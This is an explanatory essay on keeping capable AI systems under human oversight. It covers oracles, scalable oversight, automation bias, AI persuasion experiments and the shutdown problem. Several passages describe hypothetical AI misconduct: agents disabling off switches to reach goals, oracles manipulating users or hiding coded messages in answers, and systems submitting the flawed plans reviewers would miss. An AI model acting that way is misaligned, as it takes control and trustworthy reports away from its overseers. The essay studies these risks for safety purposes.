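Cyber defence is the strongest case for letting a system act first. If an intruder is copying customer records, a thirty-minute review gives them thirty more minutes to copy. AI systems can also be good at this work. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, that banned human help. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about.

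The competition shows that machines can find and repair flaws without help, but not that they can safely change a live system, where a bad repair may do more damage than the flaw. Ghanem would let a defensive system block a suspicious source at once if the block expires automatically. The system could also install a repair on a small part of the network if the repair has passed fixed tests and the software can automatically revert to the old version. It would need a person's approval to disconnect a whole machine unless the company has tested that it can restore the machine automatically.

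The same action can therefore need to wait on one machine but not on another. If the defence wrongly disconnects an office laptop, one employee loses an hour's work. Wrongly disconnecting the computer that controls the substations could cause the blackout that the intruder wanted. An attacker who learns how the defence reacts may also try to provoke it into shutting out legitimate users. Fast reactions are worth having when a false alarm would do little harm, and the company has to determine whether this is true of each machine before an attack.

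### Small steps that add up

Every rule so far applies to one action at a time. Suppose the agent may raise the load limit on a line by 2% without asking. Each increase is small, familiar and easy to undo. After twenty of them, the limit is 49% higher, a change the director would never have approved. Huang and Zhou call such actions "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

The company can fix this case by measuring each increase from the original limit instead of the latest one. But the fix works only for totals that somebody thought of measuring. Suppose the agent takes one line out of service for maintenance, moves its current to a second line and makes the alarm on the second line less sensitive. The company permits each of these steps, but together they leave a city dependent on a single line whose alarm may miss a fault. No running total covers this combination, because the steps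 are of different kinds. Several agents could also take one step each while staying within their own limits.

A better safeguard is to check the situation that the steps would produce together. Grid engineers already test whether the network would survive the loss of any one component. The control software could run that test before every change and refuse any change that fails, however small. Few other fields have such a clear test. Where none exists, the company can require the agent to submit its whole plan for review, though a system with harmful goals might leave out the important step.

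Permissions can also widen gradually. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted it mid-task to supply missing context or corrections, so the figures can't show that watching catches dangerous acts. Ghanem's requirement that a named person approve each widening at least makes it a deliberate decision.

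### Advice that people follow at once

Suppose the company takes away all the agent's accounts and lets it only advise. At 14:10 it displays "disconnect the eastern district now", and the operator does so five seconds later. Although she formally made the decision, in practice she did little more than delay the action by five seconds. The gate let the message through because it was only text.

The company can close this gap by sorting advice by the action it recommends. If the agent would have to wait three days to change a protective setting, an engineer who makes the change on its advice should wait three days too. Ghanem also suggests that people record their own judgment before they see the system's, which is practical for a planned change but not for an emergency. Neither measure works once the advice leaves the company. For example, if an AI system tells a million savers to withdraw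 their money from a bank, nobody can make them all wait.

### Systems that only answer questions

The strictest scope limit is to let a system only answer questions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls such a system an oracle. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own to pursue aims that may be long-range. The grid agent is a genie because it waits between commands, but once told to reduce losses, it can make forty dangerous decisions before it waits again.

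Bostrom suggests that a genie or a sovereign might describe its plan before acting. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, argues that this probably wouldn't help much, because the system would have to summarise an enormous plan and, if it is wrong about what people value, wouldn't know which details to mention. Bostrom also suggests that anyone who wants to confine a genie tightly might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions, which amounts to using an oracle.

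The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who has done much of the research on whether oracles would be safe, warned in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that an oracle could manipulate its users, design useful technology with hidden flaws or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off. He still thought oracles safer than systems that act, because an oracle has no factory or laboratory of its own. People who disagree about other things could also agree that a safe oracle should stay confined and answer accurately, whereas a safe sovereign would also need the right values, which people would disagree about.

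One of Armstrong's safeguards is to let the AI answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". This leaves far less room for persuasion than free text, but he acknowledged that it doesn't remove the danger. Twenty such answers can form about 3.5 billion different sequences, enough to carry a short coded message, and even a truthful "yes" can influence people in harmful ways.

Armstrong also proposed asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and checking a random selection after the oracle has answered. If a thousand checked answers are all correct, people can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the rest are wrong. Among 100,000 answers, that still allows for almost 300 wrong ones, any of which might be the one that matters. The method also excludes questions that people can't solve, which are the ones they most want to ask a superintelligence.

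An oracle's answers can also make themselves come true. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may word its answer to make it come true. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which chooses its answer as if nobody will ever read it. The software occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and the designers score the oracle's accuracy only on those occasions, so it has no incentive to influence its readers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) confirms this in a formal model of the incentives.

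This is a good reply to part of the objection that an oracle's answers change the world. The design removes the oracle's reason to manipulate people, but its answers still affect whoever reads them. The design is useful for warnings, since "there will be a blackout on Friday if nobody reads this" gives the grid company a chance to prevent the blackout. It is less useful for advice, because the company also wants to know what will happen if it reads the answer and acts on it.

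### Bengio's "Scientist AI"

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a deeper objection, which the reading group's guide reprints. He argued that an oracle needs goals even though it only answers questions, because finding a superintelligent answer means choosing what to investigate and which ideas to pursue, and a system needs goals to make those choices. If he is right, an oracle is a confined agent.

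The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are trying to build a system without that problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, means of acting and goals of its own, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

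*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two features of training that are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. The first addresses the risk that current language models, which learn to imitate human writing, may pick up human drives. Most of the training text would be labelled as claims people made, so the system would have to work out what is true and why people made those claims, instead of learning to talk as they do. The second is that training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The system could predict that its answer will start a bank run, but its training would not have favoured answers that do.

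Bengio and colleagues argue mathematically that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. They group together possible systems that score equally well in training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous systems in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which the training process could multiply that share. The chance of getting a dangerous system is then at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

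Those figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured either number. The authors argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false predictions, which a system is unlikely to produce by accident, and that *C* is small because the training never rewards harmful effects. Both arguments are reasonable, but the conclusion depends on them. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and the authors specify what the labelling of the training text must achieve but do not yet provide a complete method for it.

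### Adding the power to act

The most practical objection to oracles is that their users will turn them into agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that someone could build a harness around a Scientist AI, as companies do around language models. The harness would repeatedly query the AI about what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carry out the answer. Bostrom had similarly pointed out that oracles, genies and sovereigns can more or less imitate one another.

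The reply is to use the Scientist AI as a guard as well. Before an agent takes an important action, the guard estimates how likely the action is to cause particular harms, and the software blocks it if the estimate is above a fixed threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The same test applies to answers, since giving an answer is also an act. The guard would help with estimating possible harm, which is the weakest part of the sorting rules, and it works fast enough when a person would be too slow. People would still have to choose the harms and the threshold, and the guard would have to be at least as capable as the system it checks.

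But the guard protects only those who use it. Bengio and colleagues' proof doesn't cover the safety of agents built on their system, and someone who obtains a copy of the system could connect it to tools without the guard. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that technical measures alone can't deal with this, and also calls for legislation and international treaties.

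## Whether people can judge what a superintelligence proposes

A company that requires a person's approval for risky actions relies on that person to tell a good proposal from a bad one. When the grid company's engineer signs off on a change to forty substations, her approval is meaningful only if she understands what the plan will do and how it could go wrong, has enough time to examine it, can refuse without suffering for it, and has evidence about the plan that the system has not shaped.

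A person can understand a plan without being able to invent it. Patients consent to operations they couldn't perform, because they know the main risks and people other than the surgeon have checked the surgeon's training and results. The engineer likewise needs to know what will change, what the alternatives are and what would make the plan fail.

The company can give her time and protect her when she says no, however capable the system is. It is much harder to ensure that she understands the plan and has evidence that doesn't come from the system. A superintelligence's plan might depend on physics she has never learned, and the system might be the only thing able to explain it. Three extra days would then help her less than they would with a colleague's plan, because the physics might take a year to learn.

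Her freedom to refuse is also less secure than it looks. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and she catches 90% of harmful plans but wrongly objects to 5% of good ones. For every 1,000 plans, she will make about 50 mistaken objections and, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so more than 98% of her objections will be wrong. Her managers will notice this long before she prevents a disaster, and the more reliable the system is, the harder it will be for her to block its plans.

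### How people supervise machines

People tend to defer to the machines they supervise, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A supervisor may do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research showing that experts do this too, and that the habit persists despite training and explicit instructions to check. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

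Overruling the machine more often does not solve the problem if people overrule it in the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and so detained more people. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In a more encouraging case that Green mentions, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

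He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, 23 of which were proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can avoid this restriction by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. Others require that a person be free to overrule the algorithm. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. They generally call for the overseer to understand the algorithm, yet in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing how a model worked made people worse at catching its errors.

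Green concludes that these policies create a false sense of security. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to present evidence that its form of oversight works and then get public approval. Most of his evidence concerns fairly simple tools, such as risk scores for courts, so it can't show that every kind of review will fail. But reviewing a superintelligence could be harder because, unlike a risk score, it could argue for its own proposals.

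Human supervisors also have trouble staying attentive. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Researchers call this vigilance decay, and Perez points out that it affects anyone who must monitor a process that rarely needs action. An engineer who supervises a very reliable agent has this kind of job. Perez also cites exercises in which AI models undermined the oversight meant to catch them. The models succeeded as much because the evaluators grew inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilful.

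Another risk is that people approve requests by reflex, which Huang and Zhou call "approval fatigue" but don't measure. Experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent more often let it work without approvals, which might be due to this fatigue or to trust that the agent has earned. A company could find out which by mixing deliberately dangerous requests with real ones and counting how many of the dangerous ones people approve. Airport software similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage.

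### Pilots who land anyway

Aviation has unusually clear data on how often trained people stop when the rules tell them to. If an airliner is coming in too fast, too high or out of line with the runway, its approach is "unstable", and airline policies generally require the crew to climb away and try again, which is called a go-around. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3% of those, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). In 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 would be unstable, and crews would abandon about 120 of them.

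These pilots understand the aircraft and will share the consequences of a crash. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, Blajev and Curtis (2017) used surveys of pilots and managers to find out why pilots so rarely comply. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic and were not very aware of the risks. Managers were largely disengaged, and the whole industry had come to accept non-compliance as normal.

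Some of those pilots may have been right to continue. Go-arounds are also dangerous, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits, in one in ten of them. But an earlier study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which aircraft run off the runway, found that going around could have prevented 83% of them. Blajev and Curtis recommend criteria that pilots find credible, automatic alerts, compliance targets, and a follow-up without punishment whenever a crew continues to an unstable landing. The grid company could copy most of this. If its rules require the engineer to reject too many plans that turn out to be fine, she will learn to ignore the rules.

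### Responsibility without control

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person in the loop, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. They hope to combine a machine's speed and consistency with a person's judgment. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns that the combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both. The person slows the machine down, yet it still works too fast for the person to make an informed decision. The grid company would have both problems if it held every plan for three days and the engineer then signed without reading.

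They call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Such lists cover the person and the machine separately, so they leave out the errors that come from putting the two together. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff had the authority to act but lacked reliable evidence, and they took actions that uncovered the reactor core. Their instruments showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core.

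A reviewer can also make good work worse. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a randomized trial at Yale with more than 500 professionals, in which stronger AI models produced better work until people reviewed it. The reviewers often edited the best output back towards the average. This evidence comes from a newsletter's summary, and editing for quality is different from vetoing a dangerous plan, but it shows how a reviewer less capable than the system could reduce the system's value to the company without making it safer.

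When such an arrangement fails, the person in it may take the blame. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials did not describe it adequately. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The grid company's engineer would be one if her signature made her responsible for a plan she had no real chance of understanding.

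Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what each person is there to do, and then to regulate the person and the machine together. They don't argue for removing people. Someone who can't find a technical error might still help by slowing things down, giving reasons to those affected, or refusing a plan that serves the wrong purpose. But the company shouldn't count any of these jobs as a check on the engineering.

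### When the proposer is also the better persuader

The engineer will probably learn about the plan from the system that wrote it, so it matters how persuasive that system is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

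The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than they did. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

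The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that also suggest factual detail is the main cause, while the evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed.

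These results do not show that an AI system can talk any engineer into anything. The participants were online volunteers giving opinions on political questions, and nobody had told them whether they were talking to a machine. The engineer knows she is talking to a machine, is responsible for the result and can consult instruments. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

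Two findings should still worry her employer. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied. The persuasion also changed what people did, as well as what they said. In the fourth experiment, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift to Save the Children by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. None of the AI systems was a superintelligence, which might persuade people in ways these experiments did not measure.

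The grid company could limit the length of the agent's explanations, keep it from chatting with the engineer while she decides, and have someone other than the agent choose which data she sees. A waiting period might also help, but this study doesn't establish that. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but they did not measure it after three days.

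### Checking can be easier than inventing

People can often check a solution they could never have found, which is the best reply to these doubts. Someone looking for the factors of 8,633 by dividing it by each prime number in turn will find 89 × 97 on the 24th attempt, but someone who already has the answer can check it with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get larger. A computer can multiply two prime numbers of several hundred digits almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the two primes from the result.

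If a superintelligence's proposals were all like this, people could use them without trusting the system or knowing how it found them. A machine-checked proof comes closest. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a fairly small program then tests every step against fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasively it is written. The proof may be a million lines long, but people only have to trust the checking program and understand the statement it has verified.

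But that statement can be hard to understand. The agent might prove that its plan never overloads a line as long as demand stays below 5,000 megawatts and the lines match the company's records. If demand reaches 5,200 megawatts, or the records are ten years old, the proof is still valid but the lines may overload. Someone has to notice these assumptions and check whether they are true, which means inspecting the lines.

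A biological plan is much harder to check. Suppose a superintelligence designs a virus that spreads among wild animals and immunises them against a disease. No set of fixed rules can tell us whether this is safe, so people would test it. If the virus kills one animal in 10,000, a trial on 3,000 animals has about a 74% chance of recording no deaths from it, but the virus would kill about 10,000 animals in a population of 100 million. A small trial would also show little about how the virus evolves over years in the wild, and nobody could recall the virus after its release.

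People may not even agree on what counts as success for a social plan, such as a new national pension system. A trial in one town can't show what happens to wages and savings when a whole country changes its behaviour. Reviewers do have the advantage of knowing what they want. A citizen who can't follow the economics can still reject a plan if she is able to find out that it leaves widows without an income.

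Checking also gets harder when the proposer is trying to pass the check. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of flawed plans. If the flaws are accidents, one flawed plan in a hundred gets past her. But a system that can predict her judgment could write a hundred flawed plans and submit only the one she would miss. A proof checker without bugs doesn't have this weakness, because it accepts no invalid proofs.

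### Using AI systems to review AI systems

A reviewer can get help from other AI systems. One might search the grid agent's plan for its worst flaw and report that line 14 will overload if substation 9 fails. The engineer can test that claim in a simulator, which is far easier than judging the whole plan and doesn't require her to trust the reviewing system. If that system reports no flaws, she learns much less, because it may have missed or concealed one.

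The reviewing system needs evidence of its own. Huang and Zhou cite research showing that language models can't reliably correct their own mistakes without outside feedback, and that critics using tools such as calculators or software tests consistently did better than models that only criticised themselves. They also cite an experiment in which several copies of a model improved their accuracy by debating one another, but warn that merging the copies' answers without a structured debate can amplify errors.

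Adding more reviewers doesn't help with mistakes that they all make. If every reviewing system misses the same 5% of flaws, a hundred systems will miss them too. Copies of one model might also share a harmful goal and approve each other's plans. The company can reduce this risk by using systems from different developers, or an older model that it has more reason to trust. An older model will probably be weaker, so the company may have to choose between a reviewer that is independent and one that is clever enough to find the flaw.

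One proposal for helping a weaker judge supervise stronger systems is to have two of them argue for opposite answers while the judge decides between them. Its proponents hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. AI judges answered 48% of the questions correctly without a debate and 76% after reading one. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%.

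This is encouraging, but the judges had help that the engineer might not get. Software checked whether the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. Every question also had a correct answer in the text, whereas no text contains the right answer about next summer's demand for electricity. The judges' disadvantage was mainly a lack of information, but a person facing a superintelligence might have all the information and still be unable to follow the argument.

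Joshua Engels and colleagues studied differences in ability more directly in 2025. They used games to estimate how often a chain of AI overseers, each somewhat stronger than the last, would succeed against a system well above the first overseer's level. They set the gap at 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means the stronger player should score about ten points in eleven games. The overseers succeeded about 52% of the time in a debating game, but only about 10% of the time at finding a weakness deliberately hidden in computer code. The success rates fell further as the gap widened. These are estimates from simplified games, and better methods may improve on them, but a 10% success rate would be far too low for plans that could do irreversible harm.

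The company could therefore refuse any plan that its own people and tools can't check, however good the system's explanation sounds. It would lose some excellent plans, perhaps even the best ones, and would face pressure to relent if a competitor accepted such plans. It could also ask the system for a less ambitious plan that is easier to check. An engineer who can't evaluate a redesign of the whole network may still be able to judge a change to one substation that she can reverse the same afternoon.

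## Why a capable system might resist being switched off

An engineer who can't judge the grid agent's plan might let the agent start and switch it off if something goes wrong. That works only if the agent doesn't interfere. The usual argument for expecting resistance requires only that the agent has a goal and enough foresight to recognise that the off switch could prevent it from reaching that goal. The agent doesn't need to fear death or have a will, which Samuel thought machines lacked and would need in order to have purposes of their own.

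Suppose the agent's goal is to cut this month's losses by 5%, and it has a 90% chance of success if nobody interferes. It estimates a 20% chance that the engineer will switch it off too early, which lowers its chance of success to 72%. Disabling the switch would raise it back to 90%. An agent that always picks the action most likely to achieve its goal will therefore disable the switch, for the same reason that it would route current around a broken line.

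The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Russell's version is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and he thought the same was true of curing cancer or calculating the digits of pi. In 2012 Bostrom made the argument part of a broader thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or acquiring money, help with a very wide range of final goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, points out that a robot could be indifferent between life and death and still have to avoid death to finish its task.

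### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the system has a single goal and does whatever best serves it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have many goals, some of which may count against resisting. If the grid agent aims both to reduce losses and to do what the engineers ask, disabling the switch helps with the first aim but defeats the second. Its choice then depends on how much weight each aim has, which can't be determined from the argument.

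Thorstad adds that people who fear a catastrophe have to show that a system would resist being switched off even when continuing to run would lead to disaster, although a disaster would also ruin many of the goals it might have. He is right that the coffee example doesn't show this. But his objection is reassuring only if the system's regard for people outweighs its other goals, and engineers can't yet measure how strongly a trained model holds each of its goals.

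Alexander Turner and colleagues argued mathematically in 2021 that, for most goals an agent could have, the best course of action tends to avoid shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that facts about most possible goals reveal little about how a particular agent will behave. Training shapes a system's goals, so they are not drawn at random from all the possible ones.

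A 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar takes training into account. Training covers only some situations, so many sets of goals would produce equally good behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the system meets a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on in one of ten ways that it could keep up indefinitely. For any set of goals that favours shutting down, swapping the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to one of the ten alternatives produces a set that fits the training just as well but favours carrying on, as long as the system cares enough about the distant future. There are ten such swaps, so if all the sets of goals that fit the training are equally likely, the system is much more likely to carry on than to shut down.

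Thorstad disputes the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone, even if she has never seen one before. Language models also apply much of what they learn to new cases, so a model that has learned to honour requests will probably honour some unfamiliar ones. This is a strong objection to the calculation, but it doesn't settle which lesson a model carries over. Training that rewards finished tasks could also teach a model to keep going when somebody tries to interrupt it. Thorstad accepts that it would be sensible to include plenty of shutdown requests in training. Experiments have found resistance in some models and little or none in others, which suggests that resistance is a real risk but not inevitable.

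### What a corrigible system would have to do

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proposed requirements for a corrigible system. It should accept correction and shutdown, tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, and preserve its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

They looked for a way to add these traits to a system without otherwise changing its behaviour. One approach is to compensate the system for being switched off, so that it scores exactly as well either way. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of this work was a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a robot has no reason to attack or protect the switch, so even a small benefit from removing it, such as freeing some memory the robot could use, might be enough to make the robot do so.

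A system's decision to obey a shutdown instruction doesn't guarantee that all its activity will stop. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, distinguishes that decision from whether the system and any agents it has created have actually shut down. The grid agent might exit promptly when told to, while a second agent it started an hour earlier keeps changing settings.

### The off-switch game

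Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks an act has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to the person and she never makes a mistake, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10). The robot does best by leaving its switch alone, because it can learn from her decision whether the act is good.

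Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. So the robot should defer to someone who errs 30% of the time but not to someone who errs half the time.

The more confident the robot is, the less it gains by deferring:

| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Average value of acting | Average value of deferring to someone who never errs | Human error rate below which deferring is better |
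|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | None |

In this example, the robot defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking a perfect judge, and does worse by asking one who sometimes makes mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is unsure whether an act is good has a positive incentive to leave its off switch working, provided that the person who can press it always chooses rationally. If she sometimes errs, the incentive depends on how her errors compare with the robot's uncertainty, and refusing to defer can be the right choice. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

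*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reworks the game with a robot that has to learn a person's preferences from her choices. In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 choices, some of them mistaken. It never deferred to her when it kept only a single best guess about her preferences. The paper also shows that if asking her carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of her preferences will always avoid her supervision, even if she never errs.

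Benavoli and colleagues found a further problem in how companies collect people's preferences. Raters usually have to say which of two answers is better, even when each is better in a different way and they can't rank them. A sensible person may then choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. A system learning from her choices treats this as error and may conclude that her judgment isn't worth waiting for. The researchers would let raters answer that they can't compare the two.

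Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as unsure as possible, because such a system would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too sure has less reason to let people switch it off, while one that is too unsure keeps asking and gets little done.

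### When the system has learned enough

The agent's incentive to defer comes entirely from its uncertainty, which shrinks as it learns. After watching the engineers for a year, the grid agent might be 99% confident about which changes they would approve. According to the table, it should then defer only to an engineer who errs less than once in a hundred decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent in their game can learn only from the person's decision. An agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, study the question by itself, and then decide whether to act.

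One reply is that a system with good reason to be confident needs less correction. Another is that the agent could know exactly what people want and still not know a fact that they do. The engineer may have just heard that a repair crew is working on line 14. When she reaches for the switch, she gives the agent information about the line, even if it already knows her preferences fully.

These replies are good for an agent of roughly human ability but weaker for a superintelligence, which might correctly calculate that people make more mistakes than it does and so refuse to wait for them. That would do little harm if it understood people's interests correctly. But if it were confidently wrong, it would make the same calculation, and people trying to stop it couldn't easily tell the two cases apart. Benavoli and colleagues also cite work by Garber and others showing that the guarantees can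 fail when the system and the person hold different beliefs about the world.

The robot in the game also already wants what is best for the person. The game shows how such a robot should treat its switch, but not how to train a language model to have that aim. An engineer who fears that her system has the wrong goal would still have most of the problem to solve.

### Interruptions during training

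A system could also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its switch. Suppose the grid agent learns by trial and error, and earns 10 points for a good change on the northern lines and 7 for one on the southern lines. Repair crews often work in the north, so the engineers interrupt half of the agent's attempts there, and it earns nothing from those. Its average in the north falls to 5, so it learns to work in the south. The engineers meant only to protect the crews, not to change the agent's behavior. If the agent could disable the stop button, it might learn to do that instead.

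In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as someone temporarily taking over the agent's choices, and asked whether the agent could still learn what it would have learned without interruptions. Some learning methods make this possible. They are called "off-policy" because they estimate the value of the best course of action even while the agent follows a different one. Such a method would still credit the northern lines with 10 points, because it wouldn't count the interruption as a consequence of working there. The engineers have to limit how often they interrupt the agent so that it gets enough experience of uninterrupted work.

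Orseau and Armstrong call an agent with this property "safely interruptible". The result is valuable because it removes one way ordinary training could produce resistance. But it concerns only what an agent learns from being interrupted, and a superintelligence could read about off switches and work out what they do before anyone had interrupted it.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 whether a system could satisfy three conditions at once: shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. His theorems suggest that the last two conditions conflict.

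Consider an agent that can protect its shutdown button, leave it alone or press it. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 50% chance that somebody shuts it down. Protecting the button lowers the chance of shutdown to 10%, and pressing it raises the chance to only 90%, since the button may not work. Suppose the agent values the outcome at 10 if it keeps running and at 4 if it shuts down. Protecting the button is then worth 9.4 on average, leaving it alone is worth 7, and pressing it is worth 4.6, so the agent protects the button. If we reverse the two values, the agent presses it.

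Thornley proved that this holds in general under six assumptions. Five of them are common in decision theory. One, for example, is that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Another is that it chooses by predicting its own later decisions and working backwards. The sixth assumption is that the agent cares about the consequences of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

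In Thornley's second and third results, competence and patience, qualities that a company would normally pay for, make an agent harder to stop. The second result is that a useful agent will often prefer one state of the button to the other, because it has to notice small differences between outcomes. Only an agent that valued both outcomes exactly equally would have no reason to touch the button. The third result is that an agent that cares about the future may accept a loss now to control the button later. In the example, it would give up as much as 2.4 points to protect the button.

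Thorstad disputes the sixth assumption. When his dog picks up something disgusting, the dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to, so its preference depends on whether anyone has given an order. A request to shut down could affect an AI system in the same way. The request is evidence that something has gone wrong, and a system that respects people's wishes would see a difference between ignoring an order and never having received one. Thornley argued that it would be hard to train a system to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that this difficulty matters only if the system is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people have urged it to stop, which is a much stronger claim than saying it won't always do what they want.

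Thorstad shows that the theorems alone can't establish a risk of catastrophe. They do show that safety has to come from the system's regard for a request to shut down. A company can test its agent's obedience repeatedly when little is at stake, but not in the situation it fears most, where the agent is powerful enough to refuse.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

As a remedy, Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes of the same length. For example, it would prefer whichever of two two-hour runs achieves more, but it would have no preference between a two-hour run and a five-hour run.

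Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two jobs, an extra dollar a year should make you prefer the one that offers it. But if you can't rank working as a nurse against working as a musician, an extra dollar for the nurse probably won't make you prefer nursing. Thornley's agent lacks a preference between shorter and longer runs in the same way, so making the longer run slightly more productive gives it no reason to resist being switched off early.

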